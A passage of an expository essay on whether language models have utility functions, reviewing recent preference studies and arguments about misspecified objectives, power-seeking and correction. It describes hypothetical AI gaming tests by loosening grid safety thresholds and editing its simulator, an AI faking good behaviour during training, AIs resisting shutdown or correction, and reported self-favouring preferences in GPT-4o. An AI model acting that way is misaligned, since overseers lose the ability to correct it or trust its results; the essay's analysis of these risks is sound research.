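To test expected utility, the researchers added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. The model compared these with other outcomes, which gave each lottery a fitted score. For an expected utility maximiser, this lottery's score should be halfway between the scores for $100 and for nothing. The two figures were closer in larger models. The same happened when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the score for "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was close to the average of the scores for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances.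 A model could choose without cycles and still fail this test, because its scores on Thurstone's scale needn't match how it trades off risks.

Another test used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. One start might have a 70% chance of leading to the good ending, and the other a 20% chance. Larger models scored each start roughly as if its only value lay in the endings it could lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.

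These results are good evidence for the as-if reading, at least for the largest models and for questions of this kind. Unlike Shah's function for the twitching robot, the fitted scores predicted choices that weren't used to fit them. The results are less informative about the world-state reading, because a sentence about a parrot is far from a complete description of the world.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the models by training probes to predict each outcome's average score and spread from the model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes accounted for the choices almost as well as the fitted scores did. This shows that the internal activity contains the information, but the model may not use it to choose. A model trained on a great deal of human writing probably represents whether people would welcome an outcome, and the probes could be detecting that.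 If editing the represented value changed the model's choices in the predicted direction, that would be better evidence that the model uses it to choose.

Finally, the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted score just over 60% of the time.

### Ten lives for one

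Some of the fitted preferences are alarming. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

They arrived at these exchange rates by asking about different numbers of lives and fitting a curve for each country:

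U(N lives) = a × ln N + b

The exchange rate is the ratio at which two countries' curves give the same utility. It depends on how much the model favours one country and on how strongly it responds to the number of lives, which is measured by a. In an invented example, suppose a is 0.2 for both countries and one Japanese life has 0.46 more utility than one American life. If the noise on each outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the model picks the Japanese life 63% of the time, a fairly weak preference. But ten American lives also have only 0.2 × ln 10 ≈ 0.46 more utility than one, so the exchange rate is ten American lives to one Japanese life. This model would also save one American instead of ten 37% of the time. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a modest bias combined with near indifference to how many people live.

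Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more similar as the models got larger, perhaps because they were trained on overlapping text. Larger models also gave lower scores to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, which is reassuring. It is less reassuring that they gave lower scores to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed, though the researchers note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

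### One ranking or several

A random utility model treats a language model's contradictory choices as noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise is enough to explain them. They gave seven open-weight models four sets of 50 items and asked them to choose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two American cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. The last set came from the Moral Machine, an earlier experiment in which people faced the same dilemmas.

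Chawla and colleagues tested language models' choices against a rule about win rates. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C at least 70% of the time. Choices follow this rule whenever they come from comparing fixed scores, one per item, with independent noise from the same distribution added to each. In nearly every combination of language model and task, the choices broke the rule by more than chance could explain. They still did when the researchers looked at one prompt wording and one order of the options at a time.

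This doesn't by itself refute Mazeika and colleagues, who let the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A has the highest average score and C the lowest, but A's score varies a lot. B might then beat C 92% of the time while A beats C only 75% of the time, which breaks the rule even though there is just one ranking. But noise can't make the option with the lower average score win more than half the time, so it can't explain majority preferences that form a cycle. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B produced such a cycle when it chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

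A group of raters can have cyclic majorities even if every rater has a consistent ranking. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model resembles such a group because it learned from text by millions of people with incompatible values. In their statistical model, each answer either follows one of up to five rankings, drawn with fixed probabilities, or is chosen at random, with equal probability for each option. They fitted the model to four fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. In most cases it predicted at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

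The estimated number of rankings varied widely across models. On the Moral Machine, Google's Gemma 4 31B had effectively one, which protected children and pregnant women at the expense of executives and criminals, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had nearly five. The human respondents' most common ranking accounted for 59% of their choices and resembled Gemma's, but another 26% came from a ranking that protected doctors and executives instead.

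Several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. It took more than one ranking to describe four of the seven models' answers about city populations, even though those questions have correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest American city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. These look more like mistakes about Denver's population than differences in values. Chawla and colleagues concede that correlated noise could produce similar patterns, and they claim only that models behave as if they drew on several rankings. If they are right, a model that behaves this way has no single utility function, even on the as-if reading. They studied only the models' answers, so their evidence doesn't bear on the internal reading.

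### When averaging creates a ranking

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model ranks moral principles, using as little averaging as possible. They took seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical wellbeing, and used one-sentence stories about someone violating one of them. The model read two stories and answered "1" or "2" to say which was morally worse. They recorded the probability the model gave to each number instead of collecting many answers.

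One story for each principle makes a set of 21 pairs. The researchers used six such sets, from the most severe violations to the mildest, and presented each in two orders. With five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this gave 60 sets of choices. All the models ran with reasoning switched off.

In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fitted the model's choices, meaning that on every pair the model gave a probability of at least 50% to the option the ranking placed higher. Coin tosses would pass this test only about once in 400 attempts, because only 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million ways to answer 21 questions form a ranking. But the models were rarely decisive, and only 8 sets passed when Wasson and colleagues required a probability of at least 90% on every pair. Six of those 8 came from GPT-5.2.

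The rankings were also unstable. The order in which a model reads two stories shouldn't affect how it ranks principles, though the severity of the violations reasonably might. Yet in 26 of 30 cases, swapping the order changed the ranking or the violations of that ranking. In one set, xAI's Grok ranked physical harm first before the swap and second from last after it. A bias towards one position might even help a model pass the test. If the pairs happened to follow a fixed list of principles, a model that always answered "1" would produce that list as its ranking. Human moral judgements also shift with presentation order.

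Most of the disorder disappeared when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over the six sets and both orders. Four of the five models then fitted a single ranking, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, however, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artefact. An example with three options shows how it can arise:

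| Presentation | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Reversed order | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the original order, the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the reversed order, it prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. The averages give the ranking A over B over C, which the model follows in neither order.

Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders, so some of the consistency they found could be of this kind. If a model has a stable ranking and a slight tendency to answer "A", averaging removes the tendency and leaves the ranking. But the average alone can't distinguish that model from the one in the table. The difference matters for predicting what a model will do in a single conversation, where the options appear in only one order.

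### Why mixtures help in one study and fail in the other

Wasson and colleagues also tested whether the choices could come from a mixture of rankings, and only 13 of the 60 sets passed. They used a different standard from Chawla and colleagues, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

Suppose a model always picks A over B, always picks B over C, and picks A over C half the time. No mixture can produce these choices. Every ranking in it would have to put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C, so A would always beat C. A single ranking still passes the 50% test here. Conversely, suppose the model picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C only 40% of the time. The majorities go in a circle, so no single ranking fits. But this mixture fits exactly:

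- 40% A over B over C
- 20% B over C over A
- 20% C over A over B
- 20% C over B over A

A set of choices can therefore pass either test and fail the other. Wasson and colleagues' mixture test is also strict, since a small departure on one pair is enough to fail it. Chawla and colleagues didn't require an exact fit. They showed that a mixture usually fits a model's choices at least as well as one ranking does.

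The data also differed. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers pooled over four wordings and both orders. If a model follows one ranking when the options appear in one order and another when they are reversed, the pooled answers are a mixture of two rankings. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, and when they pooled their own data, four of the five models passed the mixture test. Pooling tends to pull probabilities towards 50%, where mixtures fit easily. Some of the rankings that Chawla and colleagues found may therefore reflect how the question was put, not competing values. To find out, researchers would have to apply both tests to the same models and questions.

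### Choices about money

Choices between investments have produced more orderly results. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, begin with the way a language model picks its next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every token a score and then chooses with probabilities proportional to

e^(score / temperature)

where the temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice is. With two tokens, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Every language model that works this way thus has something like a utility function over the next token. The scores are even inside the model and cause its choices, as the internal reading requires. But they are scores for tokens such as "A" and "B", so researchers still have to show that the scores follow the options that the letters stand for.

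Buchanan and Foster tested this on 12 models by offering them portfolios with different average returns and risks. Each model got a score between 0 and 1 on each of six tests, with 1 as full consistency:

| What the model should do | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Prefer a higher return with less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 | 1.000 |
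| Avoid cycles | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Treat two identical portfolios alike | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third is added | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Buchanan and Foster call the requirement in the top row completeness, but it only checks that the model answers the question. The models' scores for avoiding cycles are high, but Buchanan and Foster averaged the two presentation orders before calculating them. The results in the last two rows are weaker. Several models almost always chose the same letter when given two identical portfolios, and adding a third portfolio worse than both of the others changed how strongly a model preferred one to the other. The models had fairly stable rankings, but the strength of their preferences depended on the presentation.

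All 12 models were averse to risk, by amounts that differed nearly fourfold. Buchanan and Foster estimated a number β for each model in the formula

utility = average return − β × (standard deviation² + average return²)

An investor might choose between a portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and one with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with a risk-aversion coefficient β of about 0.003, should take the riskier portfolio, which has a utility of about 7.0, compared with 4.6 for the safer one. Mistral's Ministral 3, with a β of about 0.011, should take the safer one. The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to match a risk attitude they chose. A utility function of this kind therefore usefully summarizes a model's choices in one narrow setting, and developers can change it.

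*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Models satisfied the axioms more often when they could write out their reasoning before answering. Without reasoning, they often failed basic requirements. This limits the results of Wasson and colleagues and of Buchanan and Foster, who tested models without reasoning because they needed single-token answers.

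With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B took a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payoff was higher than the sure amount. But when prompted to act as though it felt even mild fear, it never gambled. On the as-if reading, the utility function belongs to the model together with its instructions, and a different prompt can produce a different function. In one transcript, a slightly larger Qwen model was asked whether it preferred $20 or $30. It reasoned that it couldn't receive money, concluded "Indifferent", and then answered $30. At least in this case, the model's written reasoning doesn't explain the preference a researcher would record.

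### Preferences that don't motivate

If a utility function guides a model's behavior, the model should work harder for outcomes it scores highly. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among policies and among ways of saving people or animals. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

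The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described the task as a competition and said a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. For each pair of entries, one prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without knowing what the prompts had offered.

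Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Other changes to the prompt did make a difference:

| Comparison | Share of wins for the entry named first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plain request for effort against no request | 76.8% |
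| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several other explanations. Asking the models for effort improved the results, so the models could evidently produce better work and the judges could detect it. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't produce better work than a prompt with nothing at stake.

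The comparison with requests for effort is somewhat indirect, because such a request also indicates what sort of text the user wants, and the models responded partly by writing more. The result shows that the experiment could detect better writing, but not that the request gave the models a motive. Harmful outcomes provide stronger evidence, because they changed the quality of the work without any request to do so, probably because the models had learned in training to avoid helping with such causes. A consequence mentioned in the prompt can therefore affect the models' work, but their fitted rankings didn't predict which consequences would do so.

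These results count against treating the fitted utilities as general motives. They are compatible with the as-if reading, since the utilities still predict choices between pairs, and they don't rule out an internal score that affects only such choices. A person may likewise have a favourite in a competition without doing anything to help it win. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did match their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A developer who wants to know whether a stated preference is dangerous should therefore test whether it affects the kind of action that would cause the harm. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, and they acknowledge that such preferences might still guide behaviour in other settings.

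### Training for consistency

If models don't yet have consistent preferences, developers could train them to. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using representation theorems for this. The theorems state exactly which patterns of choice some utility function could explain, so a program can check a model's answers to invented problems without human ratings, then compute a penalty that training would reduce.

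For beliefs, the penalty is the largest profit that a Dutch book against the model would guarantee, per dollar of the bets' face value. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. Someone could charge it 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The seller would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 either way. That is a guaranteed profit of 10 cents on tickets with a total face value of $2, so the penalty is 0.05.

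For preferences, Andrews uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about shopping with a budget. Suppose a model buys groceries on two days:

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What it buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 loaves | $5 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 loaf | $5 |

On each day, the model turned down the other day's basket, which would have cost only $4, less than the one it bought. If more food is always better, no utility function can explain both purchases. The contradiction disappears if we count a basket as rejected only when it cost less than 80% of what the model spent, which gives a consistency score of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.2. A third theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, combines the two ideas in a test of whether one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain a model's investments.

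Some models already do well on simple versions of these tests. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on the budget score, though with only two goods and a limited number of budgets. He suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, since a cautious pensioner and a gambler may choose differently. Training of this kind would make the as-if reading true of more of a model's behaviour, at least within each role. It wouldn't show what inside the model produced the choices, and a model that passes on a finite set of problems may still be inconsistent on new ones.

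The penalty could also remove preferential gaps, because it would apply to choices that no single utility function explains. Developers who want to keep these gaps for safety would have to exempt them.

As Andrews stresses, the penalty doesn't favour any particular objective. A model that always sacrificed ten Americans to save one Japanese person could score as well as one that always valued all lives equally, and better than one that valued them equally only most of the time.

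## Why a single maximised utility function makes alignment look hard

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns a hypothetical system more orderly than today's language models, one that has a single utility function and pursues it with great skill. The argument that such a system would be hard to align has five steps:

1. The AI has one fixed utility function over outcomes.
2. It maximises that function, searching a huge range of plans and taking whichever it expects to score highest.
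3. For most utility functions, it scores higher if it keeps running and gains resources and influence, so it pursues these as instrumental goals.
4. Its function omits some of what people value, and it gives those things up whenever doing so gains it anything.
5. People get little chance to correct it, because they notice too late or because it stops them.

Supporters often use the coherence argument to justify the first two steps. But developers might also build a maximiser on purpose, so it matters whether one would be dangerous.

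### What the function leaves out

Suppose a town has 10 units of money to divide between roads, x, and parks, y, and that its people's wellbeing is

true value = ln x + ln y, with x + y = 10

The logarithms mean that an extra unit is worth less the more the town already has. The town puts an AI in charge of the budget and tells it to maximise x, without mentioning parks.

| Roads (x) | Parks (y) | True value |
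|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |

A town that starts with few roads gains at first. Beyond an even split between roads and parks, each extra unit of road adds less value than the town loses in parks, but the AI's score keeps rising, so it keeps adding roads. It cuts parks only because they use money that could pay for roads. The damage keeps growing as parks shrink, and with 0.001 units left for parks, the true value is −4.6.

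Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that:

- people's utility rises with every attribute they care about, and so does the use of some limited resource
- the AI's function rises with some of these attributes and ignores at least one
- the AI optimises completely, pushing its function as high as the resource allows
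- moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for people
- some attribute that the function ignores can fall low enough

Under these conditions, people's utility eventually ends up below any given level, as long as the neglected attribute can fall far enough. This is true whichever attributes the designers include and whatever algorithm the AI uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example shows why that last condition matters. A website recommends content, and its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The true utility is the sum of these four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16. If its algorithm maximises only revenue and engagement, the total could rise to 20, with all four at 5, before falling to about 14.1,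 with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the others at zero. If none of the four can fall below zero, that is the worst result, and the loss is not ruinous. For a catastrophe, the function has to leave out something that can get much worse, such as whether people survive.

Giving a value too little weight can do much less harm than leaving it out. If the town's AI maximised ln x + 0.5 ln y, giving parks half their proper weight, it would choose about 6.7 for x and 3.3 for y. The true value would be 3.10, close to the best possible 3.22. Even with a tenth of the proper weight, the true value would be 2.11. Yudkowsky has suggested that a small error in an AI's values could lose nearly everything. For example, an AI that lacks the human dislike of boredom might have people replay a single highly optimised experience forever. Grace points out that leaving out a value is a rather specific way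 of being slightly wrong. The town example supports her point, but only because the AI still gives parks some weight and parks become more valuable as they get scarcer.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that designers who tried to add everything they had left out of an objective would never finish. The paper's example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on how many outages occur and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the AI loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. Engineers could forbid both tricks once they had seen them, but they couldn't list every possible trick beforehand.

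Marklund and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much information about people's values a safe function must contain:

bits ≥ D / a

For each outcome, there is some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Here a is the highest of these chances. D is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. Dividing by a reflects the need for fallback plans. If each safe outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the designers have to identify about a million of them before they can expect one to be possible.

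The size of D is harder to judge. Suppose outcomes score at most 1, the designers count anything below 0.5 as a catastrophe, and an AI with a random goal would score about 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits, and the total is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger figure, because a full record of everything a coding agent will observe might take terabytes. But D measures the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. They may be that rare, since most possible sequences of messages and log files are gibberish, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

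The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. But anyone who knows that a blackout in March is bad also knows that a blackout in April is bad. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a version in which outcomes fall into groups, and learning the value of one outcome reveals the value of every outcome in its group. They argue that this may not help much, because if outcomes in the same group tend to be possible or impossible together, designers still need as many fallbacks as before.

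### Maximising less

In Marklund and colleagues' model, the danger comes from competence. A humanoid robot with a random, untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. An AI that pursues its goal less hard could therefore be safer.

One method is to keep the AI close to its earlier behaviour, as engineers do in RLHF. Training multiplies each plan's old probability by e^(λ × score), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. λ, which is 1/β in the earlier formula, measures how hard the AI optimises. Suppose the town's AI originally picks (2, 8) 90% of the time, (5, 5) 9.99% of the time and (9.9, 0.1) 0.01% of the time. Its score is still the amount of road.

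| Optimisation (λ) | Chance of (9.9, 0.1) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 2.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 2.91 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.16 |

A little optimisation helps the town because it mostly moves the AI from the first plan to the second. More optimisation moves it to a plan it almost never chose before, which nearly wipes out the parks. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some function and some positive λ do better than an AI with no information, however little information the designers can provide. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The law doesn't identify which λ is safe, and a tight limit on optimisation keeps the AI from finding plans that are much better than its old ones.

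Another idea is to build an agent that satisfices, meaning it accepts any option that is good enough. If the town's AI needs only 7 units of road and stops there, the true value is 3.04. But 9.9 units are also good enough, so the goal doesn't rule out the plan that ruins the parks. The AI might even choose that plan if it is trying to maximise its chance of having 7 units next year. A satisficer is safer only if something else makes it favour modest plans, such as a rule that it consider familiar ones first.

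An agent with several goals might also avoid extremes. If the AI has separate scores for roads and parks, with no rate of exchange between them, it can have preferential gaps, like the woman with the egg and the album. It then has no reason to leave (5, 5), since any move makes one score worse. This works only because parks are among its goals. An AI that cared about roads, schools and hospitals in the same way could still take the money for all three from the parks.

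Developers could also use an objective that doesn't concern outcomes. Marklund and colleagues contrast outcome-based objectives with ones that evaluate actions directly, as when engineers train a system to imitate people. An imitator has much less reason to try something extreme, but it is also less likely to discover how to do things nobody can do yet, such as curing cancer. With an outcome-based objective, developers could reward an AI for finding a cure without knowing one themselves.

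Current systems may not be maximisers. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and then deploy the system without changing it further. The deployed system doesn't explicitly optimise anything, though it may still behave as if it did. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe.

### Whether most goals call for power

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called some instrumental goals convergent because achieving them would help across a wide range of final goals and situations. A destroyed AI can't fetch coffee or make paperclips. If an AI's goal is to make paperclips and somebody changes that goal, it will probably make fewer of them. Staying in operation, keeping the same goals and acquiring resources all look like ways of having power.

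Tarsney (2025) makes this precise in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* by measuring an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can bring about. He models an expected utility maximiser whose goals we know nothing about by treating its utilities as random. Every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, and it isn't indifferent between all of them.

Suppose one shop sells this agent tickets to Amsterdam and Cardiff, while another sells those and tickets to Bangkok. If the agent likes no two cities equally, there is a 1/3 chance that it likes Bangkok best and goes to the larger shop. Otherwise the shops are equally good for it and it chooses at random. It goes to the larger shop with probability

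1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

More generally, Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose a situation that keeps all its old options and adds new ones. He also identifies a stronger kind of power, which lets the agent improve on every option it had before, whatever it wants. More money or computing power might provide this, at least roughly. An expected utility maximiser chooses this stronger kind of power with probability 1, and will accept some risk to get it. Survival usually counts as an increase in power too, because a living agent can normally do nothing and get whatever it would have got by dying.

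Most real choices close off some options while opening others, which makes power harder to rank. For example, two travel agencies might both offer trips to Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff and Dublin. At the first, customers rule out one city and have a 1/3 chance of going to each of the others. At the second, customers name a city and have a 1/2 chance of going there and a 1/6 chance of going to each of the others. A traveller who would be happy anywhere but Dublin (utilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0) gets an expected utility of 1 at the first agency and 5/6 at the second. One who would be happy only in Cardiff gets 1/3 at the first and 1/2 at the second. Which agency gives a customer more power depends on how easily pleased the customer is. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent will do unless we know something about its goals.

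The prediction is firmer when an agent has a chance of nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Suppose an AI assigns a utility of 1 to having such power, 0 to a failed attempt, and 0.6 to carrying on as it is now. It should make the attempt if its chance of success is above 60%. If carrying on has a utility of 0.95, it needs a chance above 95%. The general result predicts little in a world of many strong rivals, where pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things an agent may want, such as a quiet life.

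The philosophers Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad doubt that anyone has shown power to be a convergent goal. Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't count power-seeking among them. According to Tarsney, Gallow objects that if power just means the ability to achieve your ends without giving anything up, it is trivially useful and the claim is uninteresting. Tarsney admits that his positive results are mathematically simple but thinks they matter because they imply that an agent will make sacrifices or take risks for power. Thorstad concluded that earlier theorems from reinforcement learning don't strongly support worries about catastrophe. Tarsney agrees that those theorems assume a good deal about what the agent wants and the choices it faces.

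Another problem is that developers don't draw an AI's goals at random. Belrose and Pope criticise a similar argument, that training is likely to produce a scheming AI because so many possible AIs would scheme. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers elsewhere, yet training found one that worked on new problems. So the goals that training produces may not share a property that most possible goals have. Tarsney himself says he has given no reason to think that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and that they may turn out to dislike seeking power.

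Power for an AI also needn't mean less power for everyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. Once people want different things and won't give way, power becomes at least partly a contest. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett expects even unaligned AIs to mostly avoid such a contest. He thinks they will campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade, and that people may well benefit from the trade. This is plausible for AIs that depend on human institutions to get what they want, but an AI with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power would have less reason to bargain.

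### Correcting the AI along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result assumes that people never change the AI's function, and they show that the outcome improves if people can. In the town example, people should ask how much true value one more unit of each good would add. At (2, 8) the answer is about 1/2 for roads and 1/8 for parks, so they tell the AI to build roads. They check again before it reaches an even split, and stop it there.

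This fails if the AI can waste resources. If it might destroy a large park to add a metre of road, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. The method works if the AI takes from the parks only as much as the roads need, and changes things slowly compared with how fast people react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can then make a series of improvements. If the AI can also leave untouched everything that its current function doesn't mention, people can reach the best possible outcome by repeatedly giving up some of the attribute they currently value least for more of the one they value most. Keeping so many unlisted things constant would be difficult in practice.

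Marklund and colleagues also recommend continued correction. Their theorem applies to a function that designers fix before the AI learns about its environment. An AI that kept learning what people wanted could ask about outcomes it was unsure of, and designers could respond to its behaviour. All of these methods work only if the AI lets people change its function. An AI that maximises its present function usually has a reason to prevent changes and resist shutdown.

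### Knowing what people value

Language models might weaken the omission step of the case. Nobody has to write down everything that makes a town good to live in if a model has already learned it. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett considers whether GPT-4, which seemed to follow directions and respect moral limits fairly well, should change the minds of pessimists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky. He argues that a good approximation to human values has turned out to be easier to specify than they expected, since people can now get one from a language model. He stresses that he isn't claiming they predicted AIs would never understand human values.

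Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that understanding values is different from having them. An AI with false beliefs about economics will make bad predictions, and fixing its reasoning there will tend to improve its reasoning about chemistry. If an AI doesn't care about people, learning more economics or chemistry won't correct that. Bensinger also thinks that an AI which has acquired half of human values is under no special pressure to acquire the rest.

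His example is developers who want an AI to fill the universe with diamonds. Suppose the AI's actual goal is to calculate digits of pi, but it believes it will be able to calculate more of them if it makes diamonds for now. During training it behaves just like an AI whose goal is to make diamonds, so training doesn't correct its goal. Developers also can't penalise an AI for destroying the world, because no one would survive to do so.

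Another participant in the discussion answered that training can correct values as well as beliefs, because developers decide what to reward. If a model learns never to lie, but not that lying to Nazis hunting for someone is fine, its trainers can penalise the mistake. As the model improves, they can correct subtler mistakes, as a simulated walker learns to stumble forwards before it learns to walk well. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing pushes a model that has learned half of human values to learn the rest. It is less convincing about the AI that wants digits of pi, because that AI makes no mistakes for trainers to penalise.

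Barnett and Bensinger are largely discussing different parts of the problem. If developers can get a good description of human values from a language model, they are less likely to forget the parks. They still have to get the AI to pursue those values, and the delivery robot that learned to seek green doors shows how training can fail to do this. An approximate description could also fail under strong optimisation. Belrose and Pope expected their hospital planner to eventually fool its classifier. If the town's AI maximised a language model's judgements hard enough, it would search them for errors in the same way. An AI that made only modest plans would need a less accurate description.

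### The case without an exact utility function

The title of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the bleakest conclusion in this debate. One can argue for such a conclusion without assuming that an AI has an exact utility function. It is enough that the AI pursues some results in the world persistently and skilfully, that training gives it goals that differ from people's, and that people can't correct it in time. Its preferences may still have gaps, violate independence or change over time.

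In a property company, for example, the directors disagree, plans change with each chief executive, and no utility function describes the company's choices very well. The company may still drain a wetland because the land is useful for all the directors' plans, even though none of them has anything against the wetland. The directors can also see that money and permits will help the company later, even if it has no consistent ranking of every outcome.

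Developers have commercial reasons to build AI that persists in this way. Tarsney notes that language models aren't especially agentic by themselves, but people already build them into systems that take an objective, make a plan and carry it out while responding to feedback. Such systems could replace much human labour.

The weaker argument is somewhat less convincing without its assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof assumes an AI that optimises completely, and Tarsney's prediction that an agent will choose more power with probability 1 assumes an expected utility maximiser. Without these assumptions, how much harm an AI does depends on how consistently it pursues the wrong thing, which is partly an empirical question.

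### Systematic and erratic failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI models' failures look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like confusion. They ran each model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always goes wrong in the same way and 1 if its results vary but are correct on average.

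For instance, they scored coding tasks by which tests the model's program passed. Suppose a model passes one test in half its attempts and another in none. The first test adds 0.25 to squared bias and 0.25 to variance, while the second adds 1 to squared bias and nothing to variance. The error-incoherence is 0.25 / 1.5, or about 0.17, so most of this model's error is systematic.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety. The models were more incoherent on tasks where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Those tasks also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent but about as successful.

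Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. Among the Qwen3 models tested, with up to 32 billion parameters, errors on easy questions became less incoherent as models grew. Errors on the hardest questions stayed about as incoherent or became more so, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

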